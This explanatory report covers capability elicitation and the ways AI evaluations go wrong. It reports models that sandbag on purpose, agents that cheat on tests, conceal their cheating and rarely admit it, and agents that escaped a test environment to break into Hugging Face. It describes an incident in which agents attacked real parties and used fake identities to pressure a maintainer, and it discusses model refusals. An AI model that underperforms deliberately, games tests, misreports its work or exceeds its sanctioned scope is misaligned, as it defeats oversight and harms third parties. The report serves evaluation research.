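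The first method tested was fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. When the answer was a long text, such as a program or a worked solution, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 were not much better than 4. A single worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

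Training on one kind of problem often unlocked the hidden ability on other kinds. In maths, 512 demonstrations from a single topic or difficulty level worked as well as 512 from the full range. On the multiple-choice questions, the results varied by subject.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model performed better than that model but worse than it did with the password, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

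Elicitation failed most clearly on explaining mistakes in code. Even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model was capable of better answers than the reference ones. The gap nearly closed when the researchers used answers from their own strongest model. Evaluators testing a model that is better than any available expert would not have such answers.

Human demonstrations can also mislead when the model is no better than the human. Redwood Research gives the example of a set of research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to work like the experts might do worse than one that used its own methods.

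### When evaluators can only mark the answers

If evaluators have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the better ones. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, generating 640 solutions in each round and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining mistakes, but only if the model was reasonably good at the task before the training began.

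Reinforcement learning worked less well in maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. If a model gets one attempt in a thousand right, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the model learns nothing useful from it. With models that produced random text without the password, the researchers had no good answers to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because the model then produced some good answers to reinforce.

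*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) on ordinary password-locked models and a second kind designed to be harder to unlock. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

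Later tests on the same kinds of model make that ranking less certain. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to the base version of Mistral, an open-weight model, and to a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. For methods that change the weights, the figures are averages over five trials.

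| Method | Ordinary lock, base | Ordinary lock, instruction-trained | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
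| Adjusting selected internal components | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Both kinds of prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on the models with the ordinary lock. One of these models scored only 18% after full fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the lock was probably still suppressing correct answers. Results also varied widely between trials. Full fine-tuning of the base model with the ordinary lock had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so an evaluator who ran it once could easily have missed most of the ability.

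The number of demonstrations may explain why fine-tuning did poorly here despite its earlier success. Niyigaba and colleagues used 4 to 16 demonstrations in their other experiments. If they used similarly few here, the poor results are consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions need a few hundred.

Niyigaba and colleagues developed the method in the last row. It was more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning, though prompting scored higher on two of the four models. They report accuracy without comparing it to each model's score with the password, so the figures don't show what share of the hidden ability any method recovered.

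A year later, Le and colleagues partly overturned the claim that steering fails. Using a different form of steering, they recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% in a third, but the method did not work against the harder lock. The earlier claim was based on a failure to find a form of steering that worked.

However, the new technique needs examples of the model's internal activity when it is performing honestly. Le and colleagues got these from the password-locked models by supplying the password, but evaluators who had the password would not need steering. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples from another source could be enough, but evaluators would first need to find a situation in which the model wasn't holding back.

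### An auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew that every model was hiding an ability. Evaluators of a new model don't know whether it is, and a low score might mean only that the model is bad at the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it. The study covered ten methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

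A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, which here meant performing worse unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests. It had 160 person-hours to do this without training the models, then 80 more with training allowed.

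| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have classified two and a half correctly on average. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model. Even so, after the first phase the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

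Prompting caused many of the mistakes. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. But some benign models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. The team correctly grew suspicious of Oak when it improved by 8 percentage points on the hacking tasks, but they were equally suspicious of all the benign models.

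Yew's apparent size also misled the blue team. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already had for comparison, padded to look larger. The team expected more from a model that size, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

Training on a single demonstration of the test task worked much better. It raised Cedar's score above its password level on every test where the team tried it, which is how the team caught Cedar. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task, so it trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by 35 points.

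The blue team was right about Oak at first but changed its mind after a search failed. Redwood Research had described how this could happen. If evaluators train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, and the model sandbags on only one task in the test set, the training may never affect that sandbagging. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, did improve on some tests after training on others.

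Other methods recovered less. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests removed the refusals but generally lowered the test scores. Adding noise to the weights raised the best score by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't, a difference too small and inconsistent to show whether a model was sandbagging.

Single-demonstration training also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, so the team kept suspecting it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. This gain is therefore weak evidence of general skill at the game.

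Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging before a test, without first trying to detect it. This is sensible advice for bounding a capability, because evaluators need to know how well the model can do. If training reveals a real ability in a benign model, the higher score is still useful. But evaluators have to check that the model hasn't just memorised the demonstration.

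### How far the results carry over

Researchers had trained these models to underperform, and the locks may have been unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four main tasks. In the artificial task, small models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. An ability that a model had learnt to hide for some other reason might be even harder to recover.

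Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that decided for itself when to underperform might adapt to elicitation attempts, which a password-locked model can't do. But such a model might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Their study can't show which effect would be larger. It also can't give reliable error rates, because it covered only ten models over two games, with one blue team at a time. Treating a model's low score as an upper bound on its ability still requires separate support for the premise that the model is not sandbagging.

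Fine-tuning may also be harder to use on current models. Taylor and colleagues note that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem, and that open-ended research tasks may have no ideal answer to demonstrate. Their tests all had clear right answers.

The known ceiling is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking tasks with its trigger and 35 points higher with one demonstration, which is a recovery of about 270% by the formula above. Some of the extra gain may have come from learning how to do the tasks. But if the training had added only 13 points, the researchers would have counted it as a complete success, even though the same model could gain another 22.

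Such an experiment can therefore test recovery only up to a level someone has already reached. Greenblatt and colleagues also excluded gains from tools and scaffolds, so a technique could recover every password-locked ability in these studies and still fail to produce an improvement like Naptime's.

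## False successes and side effects in cyber tests

Most of the errors described so far make a model look less capable than it is. A test can also record a success for a model that lacks the skill it was meant to measure, and then even the lower bound may be too high.

Extra attempts increase the risk of a false success. Suppose a model can't do a task, but each attempt has a 2% chance of being wrongly scored as a success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 18% over ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% over fifty. Larger budgets and better tools can also increase the risk, because they help an agent find unintended solutions as well as the intended one.

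### Shortcuts, known answers and forbidden actions

Some agents exploit a flaw in the test, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it crashed some of Meta's programs without finding the memory error. CAISI found similar flaws in its private version of CVE-Bench. Agents in this test have to attack a server through a specified vulnerability, but the scoring program checks only the effect on the server. On one task, GPT-4o flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. Other models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, also bypassed the intended vulnerability on some of the 15 tasks.

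An agent may remember the answer or look it up instead of solving the task. OpenAI's models had probably seen some InterCode-CTF solutions in training. Many of Cybench's tasks have walkthroughs online. In December 2025, CAISI reported that GPT-5 had used these walkthroughs to solve a task in three cases and o3 had in one, but it reported no cases among nine other models. A model can't recall the answers to tasks newer than itself, but it may still be able to look them up.

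Agents can also do something the rules forbid, or attack a system outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Stolen answers would make the test score worthless, but the break-in is itself evidence of hacking ability, arguably better evidence than the test could have provided.

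Whether a success is false depends on what evaluators want to conclude from it. According to CAISI's *Background* to its study, a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model could have known that. To bound what an attacker could do, evaluators also need to ask whether the same trick would work on a real target. Looking up a walkthrough wouldn't, because real companies don't have walkthroughs online that give away their secrets, but flooding a real server with data can take it offline.

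### How often models cheat

Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag-guessing on Cybench tried it at least once, though none guessed correctly.

Cheating can still distort the results of a whole benchmark. CAISI cites a finding by the company Scale AI that blocking models' access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks Scale AI was running, reduced their performance by about 15%.

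*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, analyses five frontier models on AISI's own cyber tasks. It defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Every model tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

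| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

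These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and AISI does not report how much cheating would have raised the scores. Its staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result and know of no successful cheating in its published results, but they could have missed some. The language model that AISI used to detect attempts may also have missed some, so the true rates of attempted cheating could be higher.

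AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. CAISI reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did find one, using versions of common benchmarks they had made impossible to solve, so any recorded success had to be false. AISI tested five models from two developers, all near the frontier, which may be too narrow a range to reveal a trend.

Cheating rates vary far more across a wider group of models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

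Gray Swan used ordinary workplace tasks, so these rates can't be used to correct a hacking score. The rates also include behaviour that harms other people without fooling a scoring program. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a large file another team was using. Still, such large differences in rates could seriously distort a comparison of models if nobody checks for cheating, because the models that follow the rules get lower scores.

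### Checking transcripts for false successes

Evaluators look for cheating in the transcript, which records everything the model wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

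A large evaluation produces too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI has several language models review each one. The reviewers see the original score and the intended solution, and rate from 1 to 10 their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI reports cases where the average rating is at least 5. People checked the successful cases before CAISI published them. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers were considerably more reliable when they knew the intended solution, because a capture-the-flag task can hide its flag in many legitimate places. CAISI also found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much and then narrow the criteria.

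People still need to read some transcripts themselves. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend looking at suspiciously short successes, runs that hit a limit, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. The paper combines advice from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations.

To measure how much cheating the reviewers miss, evaluators need cases where they know whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This method works much like a password-locked model and has a similar weakness, because agents may use planted shortcuts more or less often than the ones evaluators have overlooked.

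A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where a misconfiguration had given Claude internet access and Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic found three, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, but found no further cases as serious as these.

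When evaluators find a false success, they can mark the run as a failure, as CAISI suggests. This removes the false evidence, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because an agent that looked up the answer might have been able to solve the task without doing so. Closing the loophole and running the task again is more informative.

### Refusals and faults that look like inability

Transcripts also show failures unrelated to skill. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025 and are now outdated, but the same faults could affect a test of any model.

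One model, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. AISI noticed that many of B4's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and found that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded these refusals as failures.

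How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on which attempts it refused. If it refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each task, and its pass@10 might be only slightly too low. If it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, the test would not have measured its ability on those tasks at all. AISI thought B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but did not report a rerun.

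Other models gave up less obviously. On ten tasks that no model solved, in 20–60% of their messages, three older models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Two models barely used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to high. AISI could not tell from the transcripts how many more tasks these models would have solved with a better prompt or scaffold.

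Simple searches find only some of these failures. When Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, they read some transcripts and found agents declining steps as too dangerous. They then searched for typical refusal phrases but missed many cases because models refuse in different words. Having a language model look for one pattern in 90 failed transcripts cost AISI about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 for one pattern would have cost about £2,100.

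Evaluators should examine successes and failures equally carefully. Their corrections will tend to lower the score if they investigate only surprising successes, and to raise it if they investigate only failures.

### The incident of 28 July 2026

A week after publishing its analysis of cheating, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations. The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access because a human attacker would have it and they needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do without them.

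On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. Its staff reviewed them and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but judged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

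AISI identified several causes, including the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, a prompt error that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The same kind of error had contributed to an earlier case, in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. A broken task can therefore make a test more dangerous and make the model look less capable. But the error doesn't fully explain the July incident, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

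Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. An explicit rule would be sensible but may not be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

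### Internet access after the incident

Open internet access probably improved AISI's elicitation but also made the test more dangerous, because an agent can use the same connection to download tools and to attack third parties. Both the benefit and the danger increase as agents become more capable. AISI acknowledges that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

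In August, AISI announced that it was adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a run. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test and do more to check that the intended solution works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. By 23 October, AISI (2026) had done what it called extensive work on security, sandboxing (isolating the agents from other systems) and monitoring.

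Restricting internet access need not weaken elicitation much. CAISI reviewed its own transcripts and found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or use a database for factoring large numbers. It now lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites, while its coding tests are fully offline. Agents in cyber tests may still need a site that isn't on the list.

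A more serious limitation is that some attacks work by deceiving people outside the target organisation, and evaluators can't let an agent try this on real strangers. They can simulate these people, but a simulated software maintainer, for example, may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Real attackers don't have this restriction, so even a thorough, well-funded search will leave out some setups available to them.

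## The inability argument: from a failed search to an upper bound

An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful task, even when well elicited. Evaluators can't try everything an attacker could, so a developer who calls a model safe because it failed a hacking test has to argue that it would also fail in setups nobody tested. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks, step by step, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They thought developers were already relying on this kind of argument, often implicitly.

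The template follows the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

### The claims in order

The template's main claim is that deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" to judgement, because they don't think anyone can yet connect test scores reliably to a numerical risk. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the argument has four main premises. Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters.

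| Premise | Evidence the template asks for | Doubts that Goemans and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the harms that matter | Published research and outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The proxy tasks are easier than the harm | Expert judgement, and experiments with people of known skill | Developers may pick tasks their model does badly on; a total score may hide a particular ability |
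| The model failed the proxy tasks | Test results and an independent review of them | None at this step |
| Elicitation was at least as good as the attacker's | Records of the search, transcripts, fine-tuning results | Attackers may have private methods or better training data; a scheming model might resist fine-tuning |

A risk model here combines a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, looks for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and exploits them. The developer must show that the AI model would not raise this person to the next tier, that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. A model "fails" them if it scores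 below the level an apprentice would reach, so it can solve some of the tasks and still fail.

### Do the risk models cover the harms?

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that if the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with more demanding ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. Barnett and Thiergart object that AI systems may have very different abilities from humans because they learn differently. GPT-5 performs unevenly on tasks that take experts about the same time, which suggests the concern is justified.

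The definition of uplift also leaves out scale. If a model lets an apprentice launch a hundred times as many attacks without making any of them more skilful, the apprentice stays in the same tier, which counts as no uplift under the template. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for further research. The gap matters more now that criminals use AI agents to speed up intrusions.

For novel attacks, the template relies on the developer's promises instead of an inability argument, because nobody can test a model on a kind of attack nobody has thought of. The developer promises to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that the harm could happen faster than the developer can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The main claim therefore depends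 partly on the developer's willingness to shut the model down.

### Are the proxy tasks easier than the harm?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy task rules out the harm only if nobody could cause the harm without the ability that the proxy measures. One unexpected route to the harm is enough to invalidate the inference, and hacking offers many. On ExploitGym, for example, GLM-5.2 captured 31 of its 110 flags without using the intended vulnerability.

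Failure on an easy task is better evidence of inability than failure on a hard one. But a developer who wants a low score has an incentive to choose hard tasks, and because these also look more realistic, the choice can pass for rigour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of possible defeaters for the inability argument template. To illustrate resisting confirmation bias, it describes an evaluator who notices that a proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

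Failure on even an easy task is evidence of inability only if the elicitation was good. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored near zero on Meta's short exercises with Meta's prompt, but it later found a real flaw in SQLite.

The human baselines add errors in both directions. Goemans and colleagues point out that study volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. If the apprentices don't try very hard, the danger threshold will be too low, which errs on the side of caution. If the non-experts don't try very hard to use the model, it will look less helpful than it is.

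### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose that a model makes 60 independent attempts at one task and fails every time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the relevant limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is the value at which that chance has fallen to α:

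(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If all 60 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just below 4.9%.

If the rate is 4.9%, an attacker who also makes 60 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The two 95% figures match because the limit is defined as the success rate at which 60 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. So if evaluators make only as many attempts as the attacker, and all of them fail, they still can't rule out that the attacker would nearly always succeed at least once.

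To rule out that possibility, evaluators need many more runs than the attacker. If the attacker makes k attempts and the evaluators want to be 95% confident that the overall chance of success is below q, they need about

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

failures and no successes. For 60 attempts and a 10% chance, that is 1,706 runs, or about 28 for each of the attacker's. At $10 a run, AISI's average with 50 million tokens, this would cost about $17,000 for one task. At the $85 that a full run on The Last Ones cost with Claude Opus 4.6, it would cost about $145,000.

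Evaluators more often spread their runs over many tasks, which weakens the limit for each one. Suppose the 60 failures are five attempts at each of 12 tasks. The average success rate is still below 4.9% with 95% confidence, but for any one task, five failures only show that the rate is below 45%. The limit for each task matters when an attacker can choose among targets, because the risk then depends on the easiest task rather than the average.

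The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a missing software package caused every failure, 60 attempts give no more evidence than one. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because nobody in a small trial came to harm.

These limits apply only to the setup that was tested. Even 6,000 failures with one set of tools and one prompt would put no limit on the success rate with different ones. The argument needs its fourth premise to cover untried setups.

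### Comparing the red team with the attacker

Under the template, elicitation falls short if evaluators do less than the threat actor could foreseeably do. A modest effort may be enough to match a novice. To match the most sophisticated actors, evaluators should use the best available prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until the gains diminish. Diminishing gains are a fallible sign that little capability is left to elicit, as GPT-4 Turbo's plateau with Meta's prompt showed.

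Redwood Research's comparison of labour and skill makes this premise easier to check. Nobody can observe a model's best possible performance, but an auditor can find out how many people worked on the elicitation, for how long, with what experience and with how much computing power. The auditor can then estimate the same things for the attacker.

It matters whether the comparison is with one attacker or with all of them. The template describes individuals, and gives everyone from a complete novice to a security practitioner with up to ten years' experience a budget of at most $1,000. Redwood Research compares its 100 contractors with the likely combined pool of lone terrorists. The pool is the better comparison, because 10,000 people who each spend $1,000 looking for a setup that works spend $10 million in total, and one success can spread to the rest.

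Even $1,000 would pay for more than many tests try. It would cover about 100 runs at AISI's average cost for runs with 50 million tokens, or 11 full runs on The Last Ones at $85 each. An evaluator who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens has therefore spent less on each than a novice could afford. Where performance is still rising with token use at that point, the difference in spending affects the result.

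The comparison between the red team and a lone attacker works best at a fixed date, because the red team can read everything the attacker can read. Over time, researchers around the world will publish scaffolds and training methods that no single team would have found, and attackers can download them. Redwood Research writes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The red team can stay ahead of the lone attacker if it keeps working, but its results from last year may no longer hold.

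The comparison is much weaker for states. Attackers in Goemans and colleagues' top tier spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation and may fine-tune models on private collections of vulnerabilities. A developer can't easily show that its red team is better than that. Barnett and Thiergart offer the partial reassurance that a state may find it easier to use its own hackers than to get the same work from a model that is no better than they are. But this no longer applies once the model is better than the hackers, or cheap enough to attack on a scale that they can't.

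Redwood Research's comparison also assumes that the model isn't sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging as a separate way for elicitation to fail and suggest fine-tuning as the main safeguard. Experiments on models with hidden abilities partly support this suggestion. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but developers would need to reassess this for each new generation.

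### How the doubts add up

An argument that needs every premise to hold is less certain than any single premise. Barrett and colleagues calculated this effect for one part of the template, the claim that the developer could detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has seven components, so 95% confidence in it requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the claim falls to 48%.

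The multiplication assumes that the components are independent. A more cautious method, which works even if they are related, adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 10% each leave at least 30% confidence. A complete safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues think very high confidence would be extremely difficult to justify for any of these claims.

An inability claim could be better supported by two independent lines of evidence, either of which would be enough on its own. If each had an 80% chance of being sound, the claim would hold with 96% probability. But two test suites run by the same team with the same scaffold would probably share their most serious fault, which would lower that figure.

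Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini, how likely the template's defeaters were. The panel put the chance that attackers' private data would undermine the evaluation at 73%, and the chance that a scheming model would get past fine-tuning at 19%. The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The figures are more useful for deciding what to investigate first than as probabilities.

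Developers write safety cases for their own products, so they may also overlook doubts. *Safety Cases* (2024), which set out the general inability argument that Goemans and colleagues later applied to hacking, proposes that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" and that regulators read both cases together.

### Safety margins and easier tasks

The most common reply to a possible elicitation gap is to leave a safety margin for it. Goemans and colleagues answer two of their own defeaters, private methods and private training data, by recommending conservative thresholds, so that a better setup wouldn't immediately make the model dangerous. *Safety Cases* suggests measuring the margin with component tasks and easier versions of the harmful task. If the second-easiest version is the hardest one a model can do, the margin is the gap between that version and a real attack.

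This works well when the margin is huge. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that no plausible scaffold would turn into a competent hacker. It works badly when the margin is similar in size to the gains that elicitation has already produced. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 20-hour attacks 80% of the time, and measures an 80% time horizon of 2 hours, which leaves a tenfold margin. When AISI raised its token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, its time-horizon estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. A larger token budget alone could therefore shrink the developer's margin to a factor of only 1.4, even without a better scaffold.

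Easier tasks have limits too. A model may do moderately well on several components of an attack without being able to combine them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it might learn the missing parts from material in its context window, so it's hard to say how far the model is from carrying out the whole attack. And once a model passes the easy versions, the argument depends entirely on its failures on the hard ones.

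The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* makes a similar distinction. AISI, whose staff helped write the template, considers an inability argument good evidence for systems of low enough capability, but says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold.

### Fine-tuning as an advantage over the attacker

Extra training helps in a different way, by giving evaluators an advantage over most attackers. *Declare and Justify* accepts that this advantage might justify a claim that elicitation was adequate for assessing misuse risk, if the public can use the model only through a monitored service.

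Fine-tuning can still miss abilities, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. In 2024, *Safety Cases* described fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available method and a failure of reinforcement learning as weaker evidence. A year later, OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, after a brief trial of demonstrations on hacking tasks had little effect. The standard for a thorough search by training can evidently change within a year.

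### Retesting and expiry dates

Because elicitation methods change, Redwood Research proposes dividing the time a model is in use into shorter periods. During each period, the developer treats the available scaffolds and training methods as fixed and tests the model with them. The developer tests again when the methods have improved, so each result needs to hold only until the next test.

The schedule leaves attackers some time between the publication of a better method and the next test, and evaluators can't rerun a test with methods that attackers keep secret. The schedule also helps only if the developer acts on a bad result. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators revoke a model's certification immediately if new evidence undermines its safety case.

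An expiry date would be stricter than a promise to update the safety case. The template has the developer revise the case when circumstances change, but someone has to notice the change first. With an expiry date, the claim lapses unless the developer retests the model, whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

The size of the safety margin gives a rough way of setting the date. If better setups double the time horizon of an unchanged model every d months, a margin of a factor M lasts

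d × log₂ M months.

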